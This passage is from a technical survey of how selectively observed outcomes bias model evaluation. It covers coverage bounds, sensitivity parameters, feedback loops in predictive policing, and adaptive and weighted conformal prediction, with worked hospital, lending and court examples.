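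These checks test how well the model ranks women, but not whether its probabilities are right. An estimate of coverage from this model would also depend on the assumed form of the equations and the distribution chosen for hidden risk.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, rely on experts more directly. If experts almost never select a certain kind of case, the method uses their judgement as the missing label. For instance, a child-protection hotline learns whether a child is later placed in care only if a worker opens an investigation. The method assumes that calls workers almost always screen out wouldn't have led to a placement. This provides labels where weighting can't help because there are few or no observed outcomes to weight, but it also introduces any prejudice the workers share into the training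 data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the method to calls about 47,305 children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers were rarely consistent enough in screening calls out. The method also doesn't help when workers have information the model lacks. If they treat calls with similar records differently because of something they heard on the phone, those calls fall outside the consistent group, and the model learns from the same selected outcomes as before.

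## Bounds on coverage when some outcomes stay hidden

Each correction so far uses an assumption in place of the hidden outcomes, for example that untested patients resemble tested ones with the same features, or that a survey gives the right prevalence. A hospital that trusts no assumption of this kind can still calculate the lowest and highest coverage consistent with its records.

### Bounds without assumptions

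Take the hospital that tests everyone in the middle and high tiers and a random tenth of the low tier. At a threshold of 0.70, its prediction sets contain the true label for 437 of the 460 tested patients. The other 540 patients are all in the low tier and have the set {healthy}. If all 540 were sick, coverage among everyone would be 437/1,000 = 43.7%. If all were healthy, it would be 977/1,000 = 97.7%. The records contradict neither extreme, nor anything in between. (The true figure is 95%.)

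In general, if nothing restricts the hidden outcomes,

P(tested and covered) ≤ coverage among everyone ≤ P(tested and covered) + P(untested).

As with the lender's loans, more data from the same process can't narrow this range, because 54% of the outcomes would still be hidden.

Some hidden outcomes don't affect coverage, because a set that contains every label is right whatever the outcome and an empty set is always wrong. If the hospital gave both labels to everyone in the low tier, the only errors would be the 20 healthy patients in the high tier, all of whom it tested, so coverage among everyone would be exactly 98%. The lender whose refused applicants all had empty sets could calculate its 57% coverage without knowing how any of them would have repaid. A narrow range for coverage therefore doesn't show that the sets are useful.

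The range is wider still for coverage among the sick, because the number of sick patients is also unknown. The sets cover 170 of the 173 tested sick patients and would miss every sick patient among the 540 untested. Coverage among the sick could be as low as 170/713 = 23.8%, if all 540 are sick, or as high as 170/173 = 98.3%, if none are.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied this reasoning to the early pandemic. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, New York 1.7% and Italy 1.2%. Without assumptions about untested people, the range of possible infection rates was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places.

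### Assuming only a direction

Manski and Molinari narrowed the range by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This was plausible because most places required symptoms or a known contact for a test. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people with a negative result were infected. The range became 0.1% to 51.7% for Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% for New York and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy.

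Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objects that the assumption about negative results partly determines the answer. If up to 40% of people with negative results may be infected, the upper bound on prevalence can never fall below 40%, even if every test is negative. Stoye instead assumed that the test detects between 70% and 95% of infections, and kept the assumption about direction. By mid-April, the resulting range for Italy's infection fatality rate was well above influenza's rate, when some people were speculating that the two were similar.

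The hospital can also use the direction assumption. If the 540 untested low-tier patients are no sicker than the tested ones, at most 5% of them are sick, and coverage among everyone is between 95% and 97.7%. The assumption also works when doctors choose the 60 low-tier patients to test by unrecorded symptoms and 20 of them are sick. Coverage is then between 78% and 96%, which includes the true 95%, whereas weighting gave 78%. The assumption would fail if the sickest patients were too ill to come in for the test.

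### Limiting how different the hidden cases can be

A sensitivity level, written Γ, limits the size of the difference instead of its direction. Mansouri defines it through the odds of the outcome, comparing hidden and observed cases with the same features:

1/Γ ≤ odds among hidden cases / odds among observed cases ≤ Γ.

At Γ = 1, the two groups have the same risk, so labels are missing at random. Larger values allow larger differences in either direction.

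In the low tier, 3 of the 60 tested patients are sick, so the observed odds are 3/57 = 1/19. At Γ = 2, the hidden odds lie between 1/38 and 2/19, and the hidden risk lies between 1/39 (2.6%) and 2/21 (9.5%). About 14 to 51 of the 540 patients with hidden outcomes are therefore sick. Coverage among all 1,000 patients is between (437 + 540 × 19/21)/1,000 = 92.6% and (437 + 540 × 38/39)/1,000 = 96.3%.

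| Γ | Risk among the untested | Coverage among everyone | Coverage among the sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| 2 | 2.6%–9.5% | 92.6%–96.3% | 75.7%–91.0% |
| 3 | 1.7%–13.6% | 90.3%–96.8% | 68.9%–93.2% |
| 5 | 1.0%–20.8% | 86.5%–97.1% | 59.5%–95.2% |
| No limit | 0%–100% | 43.7%–97.7% | 23.8%–98.3% |

The table treats the 5% risk as exact, although it comes from only 60 tests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0% to 13.9%, which would widen the Γ = 2 range for everyone to about 84.5%–97.4%. Testing more patients in the same way would narrow that range towards 92.6%–96.3%, but no further.

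An analyst can also calculate the breakdown value, the smallest Γ at which a conclusion fails. The hospital's coverage among all patients stays at or above 90% as long as at most 77 of the 540 untested patients are sick, which corresponds to a Γ of about 3.2. In Mansouri's extrapolated estimates for LendingClub's 2012 applicants, gradient boosting kept its advantage over ordinary logistic regression on the worst-predicted 5% of cases up to a Γ of about 2.2.

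If the assumed Γ is too small, the range can be narrow and still exclude the true coverage. When doctors chose whom to test by symptoms, the odds of disease were 20/40 among tested low-tier patients and 10/530 among untested ones, a ratio of 26.5. An analyst who assumed Γ = 2 would put coverage among all patients between 69.0% and 85.2%, well below the true 95%.

### Who sets Γ, and on what evidence

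The analyst can't determine Γ from the records, because it concerns outcomes that they don't contain. The analyst has to justify a value from outside evidence, and the justification has to hold for every kind of case.

One source for the value of Γ is expert judgement. Suppose a doctor thinks that when 10% of tested patients are sick, between 5% and 20% of similar untested patients could be sick too. Mansouri shows that this requires Γ = 2.25, because the odds at 20% are 2.25 times the odds at 10%. Experts can state such judgements more easily as risks than as odds.

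Testing a random sample of the hidden cases gives firmer evidence, but a small sample can justify only a large Γ. Suppose the hospital tests a random 60 of the 540 untested patients and finds three sick, the same rate as before. With a 95% confidence interval for each group, it could rule out only factors above about 15. The hospital would do better to use the new results directly, without Γ. The confidence interval for the untested patients' risk puts coverage among all patients between about 91% and 97%.

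Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, use other data to bound the difference in risk between selected and unselected cases with the same features. A lender might base the bound on a proxy outcome it can observe for refused applicants, such as default on another company's loan. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to bound outcomes directly because it is hard to reason about what past judges or doctors knew. This is even harder in lending, because a loan requires both the bank's offer and the applicant's acceptance.

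Random assignment to decision-makers can also supply a bound. The lenient judge from the earlier example released 900 of 1,000 defendants, 135 of whom missed court. If this judge had released everyone, between 13.5% and 23.5% would have missed court. The strict judge released 700, 90 of whom missed court, which gives a wider range of 9% to 39%. Because the court assigns defendants at random, both ranges describe the same population, so the narrower one also applies to the strict judge's defendants.

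Rambachan and colleagues applied their framework to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unobserved differences, the bank's credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how large the unobserved differences would have to be for the gap between income groups to disappear, so readers could judge whether differences that large were plausible.

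An analyst who tries several values of Γ and keeps the one that gives a convenient answer loses the guarantee. Choi makes this point about a related label-shift method, whose guarantees hold only if the analyst fixes the range of possible shifts before seeing the calibration data.

### Bounds on the worst errors

Coverage counts every miss equally, but a lender may care more about how large its worst errors are. Mansouri's *Hidden Tails* bounds the average loss in the worst tail, for example among the worst-predicted 5% of all applicants. If β is the share of cases in the tail and losses lie between 0 and 1, this average equals the smallest value, over all cut-offs c from 0 to 1, of

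c + (1/β) × average of max(loss − c, 0).

The same records can be consistent with opposite rankings of two models. Suppose a lender sees outcomes for 25% of applicants, all with the same features, and half of those default. Model A predicts that everyone will repay, model B predicts that everyone will default, and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. Both models are wrong equally often on the observed cases. If every hidden applicant would repay, A is wrong for 12.5% of all applicants and B for 87.5%, so the average loss among the half of applicants with the highest losses is 0.25 for A and 1 for B. If every hidden applicant would default, the figures swap, so no amount of data of this kind would show which model is better.

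A finite Γ rules out such extremes. The analyst knows the prediction for each hidden case, and so can compute the loss under either label. To find the upper bound, the analyst assigns the label with the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows, and to find the lower bound, the lowest. The same choice is extreme at every cut-off, so the analyst can find each end of the range by searching over one number. Every value between the two ends is compatible with the records and Γ.

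In Mansouri's worked example, a model predicts a 20% risk for everyone, half the outcomes are observed, and a third of those are positive. At Γ = 2, the risk among people whose outcomes are hidden lies between 20% and 50%. The mean squared error over the half of people with the largest errors is then between 0.36 and 0.54.

With real data, the range must also allow for sampling error. Mansouri's certificates widen both ends of the range so that, with a chosen probability, they contain the true ranges for all candidate models at once. A lender can therefore pick a model after looking at the results without losing the guarantee. In simulations at Γ = 2, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the average width of the certificates from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095. The simulations used the true risk among observed cases, which a real lender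 would have to estimate.

Mansouri also tested the bounds on 53,367 LendingClub loans with known outcomes, hiding about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways. The hiding rule made defaults harder to observe, with a true Γ of 3. An analyst who assumed Γ = 1 would have ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and been wrong in 16. At Γ = 3, the estimated ranges for the worst 5% of cases separated the models in 37 of 60 comparisons, all correctly. For the worst 10%, the ranges were too wide to separate the models in any of the 60 comparisons.

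These ranges did not account for sampling error, and at Γ = 3 they contained a model's true tail loss in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials. Adding a rough allowance for sampling error raised this to 19 or 20 trials.

### Which hidden labels to buy

If the range is too wide, the analyst can try to obtain some of the missing outcomes, for instance by linking a hospital's records with another's. *Hidden Tails* gives a rule for choosing them. For a fixed model and cut-off, the value of a hidden label is

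(highest − lowest risk allowed by Γ) × (difference in excess loss between the two labels) / cost of the label,

where excess loss is max(loss − c, 0). The gap between the bounds is a sum of such terms before dividing by cost, and learning a label removes its term. Buying the labels with the highest value first therefore reaches any target gap at the lowest cost.

For coverage, the loss is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. Revealing a hidden label doesn't narrow the coverage range if the set contains both labels or neither. It narrows the range most if the set contains one label and the risk is near 50%. At Γ = 2, the hospital's 540 hidden labels each add about 0.07 patients on average to the 38-patient gap between the bounds, so 100 more results would narrow the coverage range by about 0.7 percentage points.

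Mansouri tried the rule on the partly hidden LendingClub loans, buying about 16% of the hidden labels.

| Rule for choosing labels | Median share of the gap removed | Median final width after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Value per unit cost | 61% | 0.035 |
| Random | 16% | 0.067 |
| Cases least likely to be observed | 9% | 0.084 |
| Cases the model is least certain about | 0% | 0.116 |

The middle column keeps the model fixed. In the last column, the lender retrains it after each batch of labels, starting from a median width of 0.097. Choosing the least certain cases did so badly because a prediction near 50% has almost the same squared error under either label. A model that always predicts 50% would have no ambiguity, since its squared error is always 0.25, but the retrained models had an average error of about 0.135.

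The experiment used the correct Γ and loans whose outcomes already existed, but a lender can't obtain the outcome of a loan it never made. The rule also produces a set of labels that is unrepresentative by design, and Mansouri notes that a randomised audit can reveal more about the cases that remain hidden.

### Prediction sets that allow for hidden differences

A hospital can also build the allowance into the prediction sets. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) does this by adapting weighted conformal prediction. Its parameter Γ limits how much unrecorded information can change the odds of being tested. At Γ = 2, the hidden risk in the low tier can be from 2.5% to 10%, almost the same as under Mansouri's limit.

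If π(x) is the testing probability, the correct weight of a tested case is no longer exactly 1/π(x). For a guarantee covering everyone, it lies between

ℓ(x) = 1 + (1/Γ) × (1 − π(x))/π(x) and u(x) = 1 + Γ × (1 − π(x))/π(x).

The method gives low weights to the cases below the threshold and high weights to those above it. For a new case with features x, the threshold is the smallest score t at which

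A ≥ (1−α) × [A + B + u(x)],

where A is the total of ℓ(Xᵢ) over tested cases with scores up to t, and B is the total of u(Xᵢ) over tested cases with higher scores. If the testing probabilities are known and Γ is large enough, coverage is at least 1−α for any sample size.

The table applies this to the hospital with a 90% target.

| Γ | Weight of a tested low-tier patient | Threshold | Patients given both labels |
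|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.70 | 300 |
| 2 | 5.5 to 19 | 0.80 | 400 |
| 3 | 4 to 28 | 0.95 | 1,000 |

At Γ = 2, the high tier loses its single-label sets, although the old sets would still cover at least 92.3% of everyone. The method is this cautious partly to allow for sampling error and partly because it ignores the known size of the low tier. In its worst case, the 57 healthy and three sick low-tier patients represent about 370 people, but the tier has 600. Jin and colleagues describe a sharper version that would use such information, but leave it to future work.

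Jin and colleagues designed their simulations to be close to the worst case. The widened intervals met their coverage targets for every Γ from 1 to 5, while intervals that ignored hidden differences fell short. They then analysed data on a programme meant to change students' mindset about learning. Allowing a 10% error rate, they tested whether each student in the programme had done better than they would have without it. They found a benefit for 19.6% of students at Γ = 1, 6.8% at Γ = 2 and 3.5% at Γ = 3.

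### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A hospital can't determine from a coverage range of 43.7% to 97.7% whether its sets meet a 90% target. Limiting Γ narrows the range, but critics can object that this only replaces one untestable assumption with another. Limiting Γ also requires overlap, because a lender with no loans in a tier has no observed odds to compare with.

Manski and Molinari answer that reporting a single number that rests on a poorly justified assumption is misguided. This is persuasive as advice on reporting, but people still have to act. Often they need only one end of the range to do so. For example, Stoye's range for Italy's fatality rate was wide, but it was enough to reject the comparison with influenza.

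Breakdown values are more useful for decisions than the ranges because doctors can discuss whether a Γ that large is plausible. The hospital's 90% coverage among everyone holds for any Γ up to about 3.2. A requirement of 80% coverage among the sick would fail at a Γ of only 1.5, when about 40 of the 540 untested patients are sick. If frail patients often miss their test appointments, a factor of 1.5 is plausible, and the hospital would need more test results from the low tier before relying on that figure.

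## Repeated recalibration on labels selected by earlier predictions

So far the hospital has set its threshold only once. In practice it would recalibrate as new test results arrived, and the model's earlier predictions would have influenced which patients were tested. An error in one round can then distort the data used in the next.

### Patrols that return to where officers recorded crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study this loop with a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Each day, software sends a police officer to one of two areas, A or B, using only the crimes officers have recorded in each area. The model represents these records as an urn containing balls of two colours, one colour for each area.

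1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. This happens with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B.

A's share of the balls is both the software's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, A's share settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with many balls, the share usually stays close to its starting value. In the researchers' data, two districts in Oakland, California, had 609 and 379 past incidents. An urn starting with those numbers would settle close to 62% for the first district even if both had the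 same amount of crime.

If the rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Take rates of 10% in A and 11% in B. When A's share of the balls is x, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)),

which is below x for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 50% it is 47.6%, which is A's correct share. But the share doesn't stop there, because at 47.6% the next ball is again less likely than that to be A's.

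The theorem describes the limit, which may take very long to reach. If each random step is replaced by its average, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour needs about 350 billion recorded crimes before B's share reaches 90%. B's share grows much faster if the crime rates differ more or the software discards old records. In a simulation of the two Oakland districts, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, and the estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Patrols converged on the first district, although its correct share of patrols was 56.7%.

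The urn model is biased because it counts recorded crimes without adjusting for the number of patrols in each area. Ensign and colleagues correct this by having the software draw a second ball at random and add the new ball only if the second is the other colour. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A, and a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in either area. Officers record nine crimes in A and one in B. The correction keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, which leaves an average of 0.9 crimes from each area. Weighting each record by one over the chance of a patrol there would have the same effect without discarding data.

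With the correction, the simulated patrols settled around the correct shares. The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, because it only filters the program's inputs. Including crimes that residents report, which don't depend on patrols, weakened the runaway feedback but did not stop it.

The correction assumes that officers on patrol discover crime at its true rate. If they record more offences per patrol in one area than in another with the same amount of crime, the filter can't remove the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may then fail.

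### Adaptive conformal inference

Prediction sets can go through the same loop. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the sets after every case. Their method has a fixed target error rate α and a working rate α_t, which changes over time. The threshold for case t is the (1 − α_t) quantile of past scores. Once the label arrives, err_t is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise, and the method updates the working rate with a step size γ:

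α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005. At a 90% target, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises the rate by 0.0005, so it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

The proof of long-run coverage adds up the updates. Each intermediate α_t appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T cases only the two ends remain:

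α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ × (αT − number of misses).

The left side can't grow without limit. If the working rate falls below 0, the next set contains every label, so it can't miss and the rate rises. If the rate exceeds 1, the next set is empty, so it must miss and the rate falls. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and dividing by γT gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

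Starting from α_1 = 0.1, the bound is 181/T. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 labels and 1.8 points after 10,000.

This argument makes no assumption about where the data come from. When Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell during the 2008 financial crisis under a method with a fixed error rate, but stayed near 90% under the adaptive method. However, they assume that every label is observed. If a hospital updates the method only after tests, T counts only tested patients, so the bound applies only to them.

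At the hospital that tests everyone in the middle and high tiers and a random tenth of the low tier, a threshold of 0.70 covers 95% of tested patients and a threshold of 0.30 covers 75%. With a small step size, the method alternates between the two, using 0.70 about 74% of the time, which brings average coverage to 90% among tested patients and about 93% among all patients.

For the lender that approves only the low tier, the difference is much larger and in the other direction. The set {repay} is correct for 95% of approved applicants, so the method makes about one set in 19 empty to bring coverage among them down to 90%, but coverage among all applicants is only 54%.

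### Outcomes of the actions not taken

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for decisions with several possible actions, such as a choice between treatments. The method keeps a separate threshold for each action but receives only the outcome of the action taken. In this setting, three kinds of coverage differ.

| Coverage | Cases counted | Outcome that the set should contain | Known from the records? |
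|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | All | That of the action taken | Yes |
| Action-conditional, for action a | Those where a was taken | That of a | Yes |
| Counterfactual, for action a | All | The one a would have had | No |

Adaptive conformal inference still controls marginal coverage, by the same summing argument as before, but counterfactual coverage can stay wrong however long the method runs. Qiao and colleagues prove this with an example that has two equally common kinds of case, L and H, and two actions. The decision-maker takes action 0 in 75% of L cases and 25% of H cases, and action 1 in the rest. Each action's outcome has the same mean in L and H, but action 0's outcome varies more in H and action 1's varies more in L.

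Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in L and 2 in H, and the score is the outcome's distance from its mean. Three quarters of the recorded outcomes for action 0 come from L, so the threshold that covers 90% of them is about 2.10. It covers 96% of outcomes in L and 71% in H. If the decision-maker took action 0 in every case, L and H would count equally, and coverage would be 83.5%. More data would only bring the threshold closer to 2.10.

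The theorem measures how much actions matter by ρ, the most that switching actions can change the probability of any event, given a case's features. It applies to methods with a separate threshold for each action. For small ρ there are examples where

expected largest gap in counterfactual coverage ≥ cρ − Lε,

where c and L are positive constants and ε measures how far the thresholds are from the correct ones for the recorded outcomes. If ε shrinks with more data, a gap proportional to ρ remains.

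This lower bound is uninformative for a diagnostic test that only reveals a label, because the patient has the same disease whether or not the hospital tests for it, so ρ is zero. The distortion can still be just as large. If the hospital tests 75% of easy patients and 25% of hard ones, the tested patients have the same three-to-one mix as in the example, and a threshold set on them again covers 83.5% of all patients. Qiao and colleagues note that selection by features can make the two kinds of coverage differ even when ρ is zero.

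### A 90% target and 42% coverage

In one simulation, the decision-maker's probability of taking an action could be as low as 0.1%. Adaptive conformal inference aimed for 90% coverage, but its sets for the worst-covered action would have contained only about 42% of the outcomes across all cases.

In another simulation with five actions, the gap appears to come from how the decision-maker selected actions rather than from the shortage of data on rare ones. The gap below is the distance in percentage points between counterfactual coverage and the 90% target.

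| How the decision-maker selected the action | Share of cases | Gap, adaptive method | Gap, weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly by features | 50% | 18.6 | 3.0 |
| Mostly by features | 20% | 22.2 | 1.6 |
| Mostly by features | 20% | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| At random | 5% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| At random | 5% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two rarest actions had the smallest gaps because random selection made their few outcomes a fair sample. The most common action had ten times as many outcomes, but they came disproportionately from cases that suited it.

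In the same simulation, the correct thresholds covered 97% of the recorded outcomes, while the adaptive method covered exactly 90%. A monitoring team that saw only the records would conclude that the correct sets were too large and prefer the adaptive method's, which were about 28% narrower.

A better score can remove much of the problem without weights. In a simulation where the actions and features changed only the spread of outcomes, the adaptive method's gap was 28 points. Dividing each score by the true standard deviation for that case reduced the gap to 0.7 points, because the scores then had the same distribution whatever the actions and features. With estimated standard deviations, the gap ranged from 0.8 to 12 points, depending on how good the estimates were.

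### Weighting each miss

Qiao and colleagues correct the update with the same idea as weighting a fixed data set. If π_t(a) is the probability of taking action a in case t, the method replaces err_t by

Z_t(a) = 1/π_t(a) if the decision-maker took a and its set missed the outcome, otherwise 0,

and then updates a separate working rate for each action:

α_{t+1}(a) = α_t(a) + γ(α − Z_t(a)).

The weights make Z_t(a) equal, on average, to the probability that the set would miss the outcome if the decision-maker took action a. Summing the updates shows that the average of Z_t(a) approaches α, so counterfactual coverage approaches the target.

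For the example hospital, a miss in the low tier counts as ten. The method still alternates between thresholds of 0.30 and 0.70, but uses 0.70 only 44% of the time.

| Coverage | Unweighted updates | Weighted updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 90% | 84% |
| Everyone | 93% | 90% |
| All sick patients | 73% | 60% |

Weighting the updates brings coverage across all patients to the target, but it lowers coverage among the sick. Unweighted updates had exceeded the overall target, which also raised coverage among the sick. A hospital that needs a guarantee for sick patients would have to build it into the update, for instance by keeping a separate working rate for them.

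The guarantee doesn't require exchangeable cases or a stable population. Like weighting a fixed data set, it assumes that selection depends only on recorded information, that the probabilities are known, and that there is overlap, which here means that every action has a probability of at least π_min > 0 in every case.

With a step size proportional to √(π_min/T), the gap after T cases is of order 1/√(Tπ_min), apart from a factor that depends on the number of actions and the confidence level. Tπ_min is the smallest number of outcomes that could be expected for any action. At the example hospital, 1,000 patients and a lowest testing probability of 10% give 100 outcomes and a gap of order 10 percentage points. Halving the gap to 5 points would take four times as many patients or a lowest probability of 40%. Qiao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order in the worst case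 unless it gives uninformative sets much of the time.

The next table compares the formula with a simulation of 20,000 cases and ten actions. The simulated method also used an outcome model, as the doubly robust methods for fixed data sets do. The last column gives the average extra loss from not always taking the best action.

| Lowest probability, π_min | Tπ_min | 1/√(Tπ_min) | Gap in the simulation | Extra loss per case |
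|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 22 points | 23 points | 0.04 |
| 1% | 200 | 7 points | 10 points | 0.20 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3 points | 2 points | 0.91 |

The close match is partly luck, since the formula omits constants. The table still shows the trade-off, because the smallest gap required by far the most exploration.

Wrong action probabilities can cancel the benefit of weighting. In a two-action simulation, weighting reduced the gap from 25 points to less than 2. When the researchers set the method to treat both actions as always equally likely, which was false, the gap returned to 25 points. Adding an outcome model kept the gap at 3 points with the same wrong probabilities. With ten kinds of case, a crude outcome model and wrong probabilities left a gap of 31 points.

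Updating the working rate after each case also works less well when outcomes arrive late, which matters in lending, where a default may take years to appear. With an outcome model, a delay of 1,000 cases raised the gap from 6 to 14 points. A simpler way to use the weights, recomputing a weighted quantile from the 500 latest scores for each action, had a gap of about 4 points with or without the delay. It was also more accurate when some actions were very rare, with a gap of 15 points instead of 23 when the lowest probability was 0.1%.

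Weighting also made little difference on the data closest to real use. On recommendations from an online fashion shop and trades in four US stocks, unweighted adaptive conformal inference was within about 2.5 points of the target, and weighted updates were between 1.9 and 2.8 points away. The shop's outcomes were partly simulated, so these tests don't show how large the problem usually is in practice.

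### Labels that arrive by chance or only after a success

Research on partial feedback covers two situations that resemble selective testing but give the method different information.

| Feedback | When the label arrives | When the method learns whether its set missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Always | Always |
| Intermittent | With a known probability | Only when the label arrives |
| Semi-bandit | Only if the set contains it | Always |
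| Selective testing | Only for tested cases | Only for tested cases |

**Intermittent feedback.** Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, study a robot arm that learns from a person. The robot asks for the correct movement when its prediction interval is wide, and at other times the person may step in to correct it. Its uncertainty therefore affects which labels arrive. If the label for step t arrives with probability p_t, the update moves the threshold q_t directly:

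q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ/p_t)(err_t − α) if the label arrives, otherwise q_{t+1} = q_t.

The labels must be missing at random given the robot's inputs and past. Selective testing in a hospital fits this setting if the hospital's labels are also missing at random given its inputs and past, and if the hospital knows its testing probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues bound the difference between the share of misses and α. With a constant step size, scores between 0 and B, and a lowest probability p_min, the bound is

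(B + γ/p_min) / (γT).

The stated guarantee covers the share of misses in any single run, but its proof averages over which labels arrive, so the proof supports only a claim about the expected share. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) states its guarantee for a related method in terms of the expected share.

The difference matters when labels are rare. With B = 1, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 cases, the bound is 2.1 points if p_min is 10% and 3 points if it is 1%. The rate from Qiao and colleagues, which includes the random variation in a single run, gives errors of order 3 and 10 points for the same two values of p_min. A hospital has only one run, so the larger numbers are safer to use.

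When Zhao and colleagues predicted Amazon's share price with only 10% of the labels, coverage stayed near the 90% target for small and medium step sizes. Large steps produced much wider intervals, because dividing by p_t makes each correction ten times as large.

*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) gives the example of a search system that returns a list of documents. The user picks the right document if it is in the list and otherwise reports that it is missing. The user's response always shows whether the list included the right document, but identifies that document only if it was listed.

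Recalibrating only on queries whose document was in the list makes the sets shrink. Suppose the current threshold covers 90% of all queries, and the operators set a new one that covers 90% of the queries the current one covered. The new threshold covers only 81% of all queries, and repeating the process lowers coverage to 73%, then 66%. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, adaptive conformal inference failed to reach its target when it estimated its quantiles from the covered labels alone.

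Their own algorithm starts with sets that contain every label and shrinks them as evidence accumulates. After a miss, it records the current threshold in place of the unknown score. This works because the algorithm uses only the number of scores beyond the threshold, not how far beyond they are. It also adds a margin for sampling error and never enlarges the sets. If the cases are independent draws from one population, then with probability at least 1 − 2/T every set is at least as large as the one the best fixed threshold would give. The total excess loss compared with that fixed threshold grows roughly as √T, so the average excess per case shrinks.

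With a 90% target and 10,000 planned cases, the safety margin after t cases is √(9.2/t). This margin stays above the allowed 10% error rate for about the first 920 cases, so every prediction set until then contains every label and is uninformative.

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, drop the assumption of independent draws and allow even an opponent who reacts to past prediction sets to choose the cases. The algorithm picks thresholds from a grid and learns which ones do well. If the prediction set contains the true label, the algorithm can work out how every threshold would have done, while after a miss it can infer that all smaller sets would have missed too.

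At a 90% target, the loss is 0.19 when the prediction set contains the true label and 0.91 when it misses, apart from a small term for the size of the set. A threshold that includes every label always has a loss of about 0.19, so an algorithm that does nearly as well as the best fixed threshold can't miss often. But the size term shrinks as the planned number of cases grows, so the theory limits misses without ruling out needlessly large sets. In the experiments, the sets stayed moderate in size, and the algorithm performed comparably to a method with full feedback.

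Neither semi-bandit method solves the hospital's problem, because when a low-tier patient gets the set {healthy} and no test, nobody reports an error if the set is wrong. Censored loan applicants were missing from the lender's data for the same reason.

### When the model chooses its own data

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends weighted conformal prediction to systems that choose which cases to label next and record the probability of each choice. Adaptive methods correct the prediction sets after mistakes and reach their target coverage in the long run, whereas this method guarantees coverage at each step, averaged over repetitions of the whole process.

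As in the earlier proofs, the argument asks how likely each case in the pile is to be the new one. The order of the cases now matters, because earlier outcomes influenced later choices. The weight of case i is

total probability of all orderings with case i last / total probability of all orderings.

Under covariate shift, the label probabilities cancel. Only the selection probabilities remain, and the system knows those because it set them.

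The calculation soon becomes impractical. With 32 random starting cases, the weights for the fifth chosen case involve about 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37 terms, or 52 million. The researchers approximate the weights by using only the latest few choices, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. Using the latest two would reduce the number of terms to 36 × 37 = 1,332.

The approximation worked well in simulated protein design, where a model repeatedly chose proteins that it predicted would perform well. Its coverage stayed at or above the target even when coverage from ordinary conformal prediction and from weights for a single round of selection fell below it. In a second set of experiments, where models chose the cases they were least certain about, the new method maintained its coverage across 70 choices, but adaptive conformal inference did not.

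These experiments measured coverage for the next case the model chose. A hospital that used the method in the same way would get a guarantee for the next patient it selected for a test, but not for the patients it left untested. The general theorem also allows the new case to come from the whole patient population, with different weights, but this again requires overlap.

The intervals were sometimes infinitely wide because the model had begun selecting proteins very unlike those already tested. Prinster and colleagues kept the intervals finite by limiting how strongly the model could favour particular proteins, which also made it select the most promising ones less often.

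## Decisions that change the outcome as well as its visibility

Treatments, loans and detention, unlike diagnostic tests, can change the outcome a model predicts. When a treatment can do this, a hospital has to decide which outcome its prediction sets should contain, even if it has recorded every patient's outcome.

### Revealed, hidden and altered labels

A diagnostic test reveals a label that already exists, while refusing a loan hides a label. A treatment alters the label, because the patient's outcome partly depends on the treatment. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls a target decision-dependent if the decision can affect it and decision-independent otherwise.

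A decision can change an outcome as well as hide one. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so detention determines the recorded outcome and hides the one the judge wanted to predict, which is whether the defendant would have appeared if released.

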